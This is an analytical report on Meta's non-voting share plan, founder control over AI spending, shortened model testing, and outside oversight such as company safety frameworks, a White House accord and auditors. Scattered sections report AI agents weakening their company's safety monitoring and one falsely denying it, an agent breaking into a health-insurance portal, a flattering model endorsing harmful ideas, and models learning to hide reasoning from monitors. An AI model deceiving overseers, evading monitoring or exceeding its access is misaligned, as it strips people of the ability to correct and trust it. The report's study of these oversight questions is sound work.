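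*Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Mark Zuckerberg sell a fifth of his new shares immediately and the rest at 2.5% a quarter while he stays in charge. If those percentages refer to his original holding, he could sell all the new shares over eight years. His stake in Meta would then fall from 13.4% to about 6.7%, and his part of a $150 billion loss would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion, but he would keep all his votes. He could therefore still make large bets while bearing less of the cost if they fail.

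Zuckerberg wanted the arrangement partly because of a proposed one-time California tax on billionaires. Meta wanted it too because, according to its *Schedule 14C* (2026), it can use the new shares to raise money, pay employees and buy other businesses without reducing anyone's voting power. Meta used to buy back shares to offset those it issued to employees, but Gerut reports that it has bought none for four quarters because it wants the cash for AI.

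However, Zuckerberg was not about to lose his voting majority because of AI spending. Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling shares before he lost it. That would have meant issuing about 1.2 billion one-vote shares at around $580 each. Share-based pay, at about $28 billion a year, would have taken some 25 years to have the same effect.

Selling enough shares to pay the tax could have cut his voting power to about 53%. Meta could then have sold only about $170 billion of voting shares before he lost majority control. Voters rejected the tax in November, but the share plan remains in place.

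A company that needs outside money usually has to offer investors either a say in its decisions or a legal claim to repayment. Buyers of Class C shares get neither. Investors can still refuse to buy the shares, or offer less for them because they carry no votes. Meta's need for cash therefore gives investors some influence, though much less than a vote would.

### What directors, finance chiefs and investors can do

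Delaware law required Meta's board to approve new shares before Zuckerberg could vote them through, which gave a committee of three directors bargaining power that the board usually lacks. In August 2026 he asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package. The committee called this excessive, and at one point its members discussed resigning. They negotiated the number down to one, with more to follow each time the share price doubles if returns also meet a minimum. In return, Zuckerberg agreed to live in California, or wherever Meta is based, for eight years while he leads the company.

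Meta's directors proposed terms that would eventually have ended Zuckerberg's special voting rights, but he refused, according to *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote* (Libbey, 2026). Entities he controls then approved the plan with 56.1% of the votes, and Meta held no shareholder meeting. When Facebook tried a similar plan in 2016, holders of more than 70% of the shares outside his control voted against it, but his votes carried it anyway. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan five days before the trial.

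*Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that shareholders have sued again. The plaintiffs say Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee, partly by threatening to block any issue of new voting shares to fund Meta's plans. They also say the three directors lacked independence from him. One of them, Tony Xu, had disclosed a personal friendship with Zuckerberg but said it wouldn't affect his judgement. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

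The committee's independence matters because, under a March 2025 change to Delaware law, approval by independent directors can protect most deals with a controlling shareholder from legal challenge, even without a separate vote by the other shareholders. *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* (Scott, 2026) reports that a trial is due in April. That is about three months after Meta plans to issue the shares.

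The courts are much less useful against a bad investment. American judges generally won't second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith and with reasonable information, however much money it loses. The lawsuits over Class C concern a deal that benefits Zuckerberg personally, but a shareholder who merely thinks Meta is building too many data centres has no comparable case.

A finance chief can warn, control the timing of payments, and refuse to sign misleading accounts, but cannot veto strategy. Li could have resigned, which might have alarmed lenders, but by all accounts she argued her case and then helped finance the plan. Ruth Porat had more effect at Google after she became finance chief in 2015. She tightened budgets across the company's riskier projects, and Google Fiber, its broadband business, stopped expanding to new cities the next year. Porat could do this because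 the founders and chief executive supported her.

A falling share price has sometimes influenced executives whom shareholders could not outvote. In October 2022, after Meta's shares had fallen steeply, the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter urging the company to cut staff and spend less on the metaverse. Two weeks later Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job losses, and he called 2023 a "year of efficiency". Altimeter could not force him to act, but a falling share price makes shares less useful for paying staff. Even so, losses at Reality Labs kept growing, and the fall in Meta's share price in October 2025 didn't stop its AI commitment.

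### How Alphabet and Microsoft differ

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet through ten-vote shares like Zuckerberg's. They used those votes in 2012 to create non-voting stock, although holders of ordinary shares cast more than 85% of their votes against it. Shareholders sued, and Google issued the stock in 2014 after agreeing to extra safeguards and to compensate holders if it traded at a discount.

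But neither founder has run the company since 2019. Sundar Pichai, a hired chief executive, needs the support of the board and of the founders, who can together replace the board. Neither founder can win a contested vote without the other's votes or some outside support. In principle, this gives Alphabet a check that Meta lacks, though the founders may push for more AI spending. Brin returned to work on Gemini and in early 2025 urged its staff to work 60-hour weeks in the race for AGI.

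Microsoft has one vote per share and no controlling owner. Its largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, and shareholders voting together could replace the whole board. Even a small investor can have influence. In 2013 the investment firm ValueAct won the right to a board seat with less than 1% of the shares, a week after the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced that he would retire.

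A board with the power to refuse may still approve a bad bet. In 2013 Microsoft's directors at first resisted Ballmer's plan to buy Nokia's phone business, according to Bloomberg, and then approved a revised deal. Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion on it two years later. The fact that Microsoft is increasing its AI spending more slowly than Meta is weak evidence about the effect of Microsoft's voting rules, because Microsoft also started from a higher level and has different customers.

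### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

When DeepMind's founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014, they tried to limit their new owner's power by asking for an ethics board to oversee the laboratory's technology. Google agreed but never published the board's membership. According to the journalist Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), the board met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Google soon abandoned it. Musk helped found OpenAI later that year.

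The founders also spent years negotiating for a separate legal status. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a structure like those non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google turned them down, and in April 2021 DeepMind's managers told staff the talks were over. A council of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain.

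DeepMind had little bargaining power once it had sold all its shares. It needed Google's money and computers, and its main leverage was the threat that its researchers would leave. Google could also end outside review at will. DeepMind's health business had an independent panel of reviewers, which closed after Google took over the business in 2018. In 2019 Google set up an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it about a week later, after staff objected to one of its members.

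Legal independence might not have been enough either. OpenAI's non-profit board had full authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. A board with the formal power to stop a programme can still fail to do so if the staff and the main investor side with the person running it.

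### Does founder control make long bets possible?

Meta defends its voting structure by saying it lets the company focus on the long term, according to Boardroom Alpha's summary of a 2026 shareholder proposal to change it. Manso's work on incentives gives this argument some support, because people explore more when an early failure won't cost them their jobs, and shareholders can't dismiss Zuckerberg.

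Mark Zuckerberg's record includes successes that a cautious board might have prevented. In 2006 he turned down Yahoo's offer to buy Facebook for about $1 billion. In 2012 he agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, which had 13 employees and no revenue, and told his board only when the deal was nearly complete. Instagram is now one of Meta's most valuable businesses. But the same freedom let him increase Reality Labs' budget for years.

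Studies of "dual-class" companies, where some shares carry more votes than others, suggest that founder control helps young firms more than mature ones. *Dual-class share structure and innovation* (Lindsay Baran, Arno Forst and Tony Via, 2023) found that companies produced more patents when insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the equity, but that the benefit faded in the years after they went public. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely, 2019) found that older dual-class firms fell behind comparable companies in innovation, productivity and value. The findings on older firms may apply to Meta, which has been public for 14 years.

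*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, is more directly relevant to data centres. It found that the wider the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity, the less capital expenditure added to shareholders' wealth. Meta's new shares would let that gap grow.

None of these studies proves that voting rights cause the difference. Founders who plan risky research may be the ones who insist on keeping control, and patents are a poor measure of progress in AI. Research on takeover defences, which also protect managers from shareholders, is divided. Thomas Chemmanur and Xuan Tian, in *Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?* (2018), compared companies where votes to remove such defences narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed, and found more innovation where the defences survived. Julian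 Atanassov, in *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?* (2013), found that patenting fell after American states made hostile takeovers harder.

Companies can make enormous bets on AI without founder control. Amazon and Microsoft both give shareholders one vote per share, and together they account for more than half of the four largest firms' planned capital expenditure in 2026. Founder control may matter more once a bet starts to go wrong, because a board that answers to many shareholders can replace a chief executive who refuses to stop.

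### Checks that a founder might accept

Heracleous, the strategy professor who called the AI spending an act of conviction, argues in the Warwick Business School article that ordinary corporate governance suits hired managers better than founders with special voting rights. He proposes extra checks inside the company, but he doesn't want to remove founders' freedom to act on instinct, which he thinks can be valuable.

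One is to appoint internal dissenters with the authority to force a decision back for reconsideration. Li lacked that authority, so she could describe the danger but could not require anyone to reconsider the plan. The role may work less well if the dissenter is only playing a part. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), people who faced someone with a sincere minority opinion produced more original ideas than people who faced an assigned devil's advocate. Meta would do better to choose someone who really doubts the plan.

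Heracleous also wants a compulsory "pre-mortem" before any irreversible commitment, in which a team imagines that the project has already failed and writes down the likely causes. For an AI programme, the right time is before the company signs contracts for chips and power, while it can still change the size of the order. The team could turn its list into kill criteria, for example by agreeing to postpone the next chip order if a new model falls too far behind its rivals. People tend to think of more reasons for an outcome when they treat it as certain, but this doesn't guarantee that they will choose better projects.

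Heracleous's other main proposal is an independent "red team", a group that looks for flaws in a plan and reports to someone other than the chief executive. At Meta it could report to the independent directors and give them its own estimate of the odds, so they wouldn't have to rely on the laboratory head who is asking for the money. He also says staff should regard challenging the founder as part of their job. He offers no evidence that these measures have improved large investments, though they would cost almost nothing next to a $145 billion budget.

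A controlling founder, however, can ignore the dissenter and replace the directors who receive the red team's report. A contract would be harder to ignore. Zuckerberg has already signed one that restricts where he lives and when he can sell his new shares, because he wanted something only the board could give him. In the next such negotiation, the directors could ask for an independent review before any commitment above a set size. He might accept this more readily than the limits on his votes that he refused in 2026, because he would still make the final decision.

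## What does a hurried programme do to safety work?

A company that hurries its AI programme has less time to test each model before release. But a company with a large programme can hire more safety researchers and give them stronger models to study.

The clearest evidence of harm is the drop in testing time at OpenAI, reportedly from months for GPT-4 to days for the models of early 2025. The evidence on staff is patchy, and companies rarely publish the share of their computing that goes to safety.

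### How a large bet raises the cost of delay

AI equipment that costs $150 billion and lasts five and a half years loses about $2.3 billion in value every month. The machines can do other work while testers examine a new model, but the model earns nothing until customers can use it, and a rival may win those customers first. Acting on a worrying test result therefore costs more as the bet grows, though the result is no easier to interpret.

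In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had dismissed its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recording from that reorganisation, an executive told the team that pressure from Microsoft's leaders to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very, very high". Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this to *The New York Times*, then confirmed it in June 2024.

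OpenAI overlooked a warning sign when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Some of its expert testers had said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but the numerical tests and user trials looked good, so OpenAI released it. The model flattered people and endorsed harmful ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. The company later wrote that releasing it had been the wrong call.

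Even a firm with good testers may have nobody who can act on their findings if its leaders object. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its safety advisory group. The index also finds it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

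### How long companies test

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its main safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups were getting only days to test OpenAI's latest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

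These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers everything between training and release and the others cover only testing. OpenAI also said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Outside testers still get little time. In the survey behind the 2026 index, two companies said the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was "more than two weeks", and neither chose the option for more than three weeks.

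Automation can make up for lost time only if a fault shows up quickly. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, does something dangerous once every 10,000 hours on average. A company that runs 1,000 copies for a day gets 24,000 hours of work and has about a 91% chance of seeing the fault. But if the fault appears only after an agent has spent three days on the same task, a one-day test will miss it, however many copies are run.

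In 2026, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of its Mythos Preview model's alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend, before letting more staff use it as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while Anthropic was monitoring the model's use inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks on networked computers were hard to test in a short period. A longer review might have caught more, but the institute concludes that companies need to rely more on monitoring after they start using a model.

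### Powerful models inside the company

A company in a hurry has a strong reason to use a new model internally as soon as possible, because the model can speed up the next round of research. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that outsiders had completed their safety tests only after many of its teams already had the model for normal use. Another company said its safety requirements were less strict for internal use than for public release.

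Internal use of a model poses a different danger from public release. Few employees will try to build a weapon, but an agent working inside the company may have access to its code and computers. OpenAI said that a model with strong hacking skills and a tendency to misbehave could plausibly sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. The company uses a second AI model to review its internal coding agents' actions and reasoning and alert staff to suspicious actions. That reduces the risk, but outsiders can't test the arrangement if they get access to the model weeks after staff do.

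### Google's four models in seven weeks

Google's releases in autumn 2026 offer a way to check whether safety documents keep up with a fast programme. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that Google was giving the first model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The fourth, Gemini 4 Neon, followed seven weeks later, on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

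Google documented Argon extensively. On 13 October, at about the time paying users got the model, it published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for Argon's card, a short document describing the model and its tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, runs to more than 90 pages and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It also covers tests by outsiders and a check on whether the model deliberately did badly in tests. Google found that Argon automated some parts of AI research but did not significantly speed up the whole process.

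The cybersecurity partners had Argon 13 days before the date on its card. They may have seen an earlier version, since Google's list shows only when each card was last updated.

The record for Gemini 4 Carbon is thinner. Google gave it to a few cyber defenders on 28 October and, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), to everyone else on 10 November. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports several safety results from Google's announcement. Carbon triggered almost 80% fewer serious alerts about misaligned behaviour in Google's internal coding systems than Argon did, and made about half as many unsupported claims. In a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, no attacks on Carbon succeeded, compared with 0.7% for Argon.

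Those results are encouraging, but Google chose which ones to announce. Its model-card list, with entries up to 5 November, has no card for Carbon or Gemini 4 Hydrogen, two of the four models. Google may have waited until Carbon's general release to publish its card, as it seems to have done with Argon. Neon came out after the last entry, so the list can't show what Google published with it.

Google has sometimes relied on one model's tests to clear another. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* says Flash didn't need a separate assessment of the most severe dangers because it was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had passed. That reasoning wouldn't justify skipping the assessment for Carbon, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored nine points above Argon on its general index in October 2026. It would be doubtful for Neon too, because in November the firm ranked Neon third, behind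 one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so Neon was apparently no weaker than Carbon. A general index doesn't measure dangerous abilities directly, but these results make it hard to assume that either model is safer because it is less capable.

The pace of releases also doesn't show how long Google tested each model. Google released four models in 49 days, or about one every 16 days. It could keep up this pace while testing each model for 12 weeks if it tested about five at once. That would require many more testers, and Google hasn't published figures showing whether it had them. Mills also notes that Argon followed a long gap at the top of Google's range, so the burst of releases may partly reflect work that had built up over months.

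### Has documentation become worse?

Google's safety work has improved since early 2025, even though the company now spends far more on AI. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model still had no safety report, despite Google's promises to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a six-page card later that month, which one AI governance expert called "meager". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November 2025, the same month as the model, and Argon's report was far longer than the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

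Other companies had similar lapses in 2025. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, Fortune reported, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks but gave no numerical results, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

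A safety report published promptly can still describe a slightly different model from the one on sale. Google told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last safety tests, and that the model card hadn't mentioned them. Most small changes are probably harmless, but a company that updates its models every few weeks will make many of them.

New legal duties in Europe and the United States may explain part of the improvement in documentation. If so, the improvement is weak evidence of what a hurried company would do by choice.

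### Who works on safety, and with how much computing?

The three large firms have both cut and expanded safety teams, sometimes within a year or two. Microsoft said that the number of people working on responsible AI rose from 350 to over 400 in the second half of 2023, a few months after it dismissed its ethics and society team. More than half worked on responsible AI full-time. Google DeepMind's main team for the safety of advanced AI grew by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in roughly the first eight months of 2024, according to its own researchers.

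Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the risks product changes pose, such as those to privacy and young users. By 2026 Meta's new AI division had teams for preparedness, alignment and security.

These figures can't show whether safety work has grown as fast as the rest of the business. A safety team that grows by 39% falls behind if the number of people building new models doubles. The Future of Life Institute asked companies in 2026 how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of research but gave no headcounts.

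The public knows even less about how much computing power companies give to safety work. The best-known commitment came from OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jan Leike, who had co-led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Gan's race model assumes that laboratories start by using 5% of their computing power for safety, but no company has published the figures needed to check whether this is realistic.

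In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The right share is a matter of judgement, but without figures from the companies, outsiders cannot tell how far they are from that target.

### Do the hastiest companies get the worst grades?

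For the July 2026 index, seven researchers and policy experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. This table shows the results for five of them.

| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
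| xAI | D | F | D- | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for preventing a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple weren't among the nine companies.

The grades show no simple link between spending and safety. Meta's grade improved in a year when its capital expenditure roughly doubled, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which spend far less, both failed. Nine companies are too few to conclude much from, and the grades partly measure how much each company publishes, so a company that tested well but disclosed little would get a poor grade.

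The index gives some evidence that competition weakens promises, which fits the race models. It finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers, and that some of them made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

### How a large programme can help

Some safety research is possible only with a very capable model. Anthropic's researchers couldn't have seen the worrying behaviour in Mythos Preview by studying a much weaker system. Strong models are also useful as safety tools. OpenAI, for example, uses one to monitor its coding agents.

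The public can also benefit. Google gave Argon and Carbon to people who defend computer systems about two weeks before releasing them to other users, so the defenders could find and repair flaws first. Google's Chrome team found Carbon more than ten times better at writing high-quality repairs than another laboratory's large model, which Google did not name.

Commercial success also brings in money that a small laboratory would struggle to raise. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has promised an initial $25 billion for health research and making society more resilient to AI, with at least the first $1 billion to be invested by March 2027. Only part of that $1 billion will go to safety, and Alphabet spends $1 billion on long-lived assets about every two days. Even so, it is a large sum for a field with few researchers.

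A company with a valuable brand has more to lose from an embarrassing product. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more cautious than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation, CNBC reported. Google nevertheless announced its own chatbot two months later. Its brand had been a reason for caution while it had no serious rival, but became a reason to hurry once investors feared that Google was falling behind. Concern for a brand is also better at preventing failures that customers notice, such as offensive answers, than a rare disaster that no company has yet experienced.

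Most of these benefits come from a programme's size, while the loss of testing time comes from its speed. A large company that released its models three months later would have nearly the same money, staff and machines for safety research. Its strongest released model would at times be weaker than a rival's, but its researchers would have the same models to study internally. The safety benefits of big programmes are therefore a fairly good reason to spend a lot, but a weak reason to release models quickly.

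### Did haste cause OpenAI's rogue agents?

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*. In June an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September (*Information Age*, November 2026). On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

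Haste may have contributed. Longer tests might have exposed some of these behaviours, and a company under less pressure might have given its agents less access. But the same failures could occur at any pace, because agents that pursue a goal for hours will sometimes find methods that nobody thought to forbid.

The number of incidents alone can't show whether hurried testing made the agents less safe. If agents cause one serious incident in every million tasks, a company that runs four million tasks a month will have about four incidents a month. If it triples its use, it will have about twelve, even though its agents are no worse. Hurried testing that tripled the incident rate would produce the same increase. The cluster in May and June could reflect a flawed model, heavier use, or OpenAI's closer examination of that period. A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will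 also appear worse than one that does neither.

So the published evidence isn't enough to show whether speed or the technology was mainly to blame. It would help to know, for each case, how many tasks similar agents had completed, whether pre-release tests covered that kind of behaviour, and whether the fault appears when testers run the same model for longer. OpenAI could check the last of these by retesting the old models.

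Google's figures for Carbon are weak evidence against a simple link between hurry and worse safety, since serious alerts fell by almost 80% during a very fast series of releases. But alerts can fall because a monitor is missing more problems, and nobody outside Google has checked.

### Planning without knowing the date

A safety project is worth much less if the system it was meant for arrives before the project is finished. Suppose a firm can fund either a two-year project that would reduce the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points or a six-year project that would reduce it by 15. Neither helps unless it is finished before transformative AI arrives, and the chance of arrival is the same every year.

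| When AI has an even chance of having arrived | Average benefit of the two-year project (points) | Average benefit of the six-year project (points) |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 years | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| After 14 years | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| Equally likely to be either | 8.1 | 8.2 |

The two dates roughly match Patel's and Erdil's forecasts. The short project is better if AI comes early, and the long one is better if it comes late. A firm that thinks the two dates equally likely has almost no reason to prefer either project. A rich firm can fund both, which is another advantage of size, but it may not find enough skilled people to staff them.

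The firm's own speed also affects the date. If a hurried industry brought the even-chance date forward from 14 years away to four, the six-year project would lose more than half its value, even if nobody cut its budget. A company could therefore spend more on long-term safety research and still get less protection from it.

Some safety methods also work only on certain kinds of AI system. Companies now monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out before they act. If a company rewards or penalises that reasoning in training, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had accidentally done this to a limited extent while training some released models, though after fixing the problem it found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. The method would be useless for a future system that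 didn't reason in words.

Governments face the same difficulty, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change but nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, change has become slow and expensive. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a 2025 California law used the same threshold to define a frontier model. The threshold seemed a reasonable sign of danger when training runs were growing quickly. But by Kaplan's account, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations, including some that were more capable than any earlier model.

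## What can outside oversight change?

Outside oversight can make a company test its models, publish the results and pay for some of the harm it causes, but it does much less to slow development. As of December 2026, no rule in force in the United States or the European Union limits how fast a company may develop AI, though the EU can order a dangerous model off the market.

| Instrument | Who checks | What happens on a breach | Does it limit speed? |
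|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The company | Bad publicity, or a fine where a law makes the framework binding | Only if the company finds its own safeguards inadequate |
| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board | No penalty | No |
| Embedded assessors | Outside researchers working inside the company | They can publish what they find | No |
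| EU rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or an order to withdraw the model | Only for a model the Commission restricts |
| California law | The state attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York law, from January 2027 | The attorney general and a new state office | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
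| Liability and insurance | Courts and insurers | Damages or higher premiums | No, but haste can cost more |

### What would make a company stop?

A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024, and Meta and Microsoft followed in February 2025. All three companies test whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks.

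Microsoft made the plainest promise in its 2025 framework. If it finds a risk it can't reduce enough, it will pause development and release until it can. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company won't release a model that would give significant help with a catastrophic attack, and it will stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" such an attack if it can't reduce the risk.

Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it would pause release or development if a model reached a warning level before the right protections were ready. Under the September 2025 version of its policy, a model with a listed dangerous ability needs a "safety case", a written argument that the risk is acceptable, and a body inside the company decides whether the case is good enough. The company also extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

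All three companies allow for the possibility that rivals won't stop. Google DeepMind is the most open about this, and has said in its framework since February 2025 that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including open-weight models. Meta's word "uniquely" probably has a similar effect, because a model isn't the only means to an attack if a competitor already sells an equally capable one.

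These allowances make sense for a single firm, since holding back prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But they let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If each new model makes an attack 10% more likely than the previous one, no single release looks alarming, but five releases together raise the chance by 61%.

The company also runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the framework. Google DeepMind and Meta have both rewritten their pledges to pause.

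### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports described in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies didn't sign.

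webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
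2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and wrote that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time". The accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

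Under the third layer, an auditor has to establish whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a firm with weak controls that work as designed would pass. The company also chooses its auditor and doesn't have to publish the result. The fourth layer is likely to be weakest at Meta, where any independent directors on the committee would owe their seats to Zuckerberg.

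The accord originally had no timetable, but the companies agreed on one with Trump's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

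### Can audits reduce the danger if the race goes on?

Gan applied his model of three racing laboratories to the accord and concluded that it wouldn't slow them. Each laboratory would still choose how much of its computing to use for making AI more capable, and would still gain as much from getting ahead. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this, because they don't restrict how laboratories divide their computing.

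Audits could still reduce the danger by making safety research more productive. In Gan's 75% scenario, doubling its productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe to 32% if the laboratories kept to their old speed. But they would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, which would raise the chance to 44%. That is still a large reduction, though Gan chose the doubling only to see how the model behaves, and nobody knows what effect a real audit would have.

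The result also depends on what happens after an audit. The AI Futures Project, the source of Gan's 75%, considered a regime where outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group judged that such a cap would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. The accord provides for assessors but not a cap.

Gan's model doesn't cover the simplest benefit of an audit, finding safeguards that have stopped working. Suppose a company's monitoring systems miss 5% of dangerous actions when set up correctly and 50% when set up wrongly, and one in five is set up wrongly. On average they miss 14%. An auditor who finds four-fifths of the faulty systems and gets them fixed cuts the average to 6.8% without anyone slowing down.

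OpenAI's recent history suggests such faults are a real problem. In both cases OpenAI described in October, its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that the company's leaders had dismissed warnings from staff well before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. An auditor who reported directly to the board might have made those warnings harder to ignore.

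However, auditors tend to please whoever pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with several hundred industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant hired its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

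Under the accord, as in the normal Gujarat arrangement, the company hires the auditor. An AI model's alignment is much harder to measure than pollution, so an auditor has more room to give an AI company the benefit of the doubt. The companies could fix much of this cheaply by paying into a common fund and letting somebody else assign the auditors.

The government also has a review process, but the public can't see how it works. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House and leading developers settled in August on a voluntary framework for frontier models. In September a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. Their letter, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), describes a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models. A secret process may help officials prepare for a dangerous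 model, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed it.

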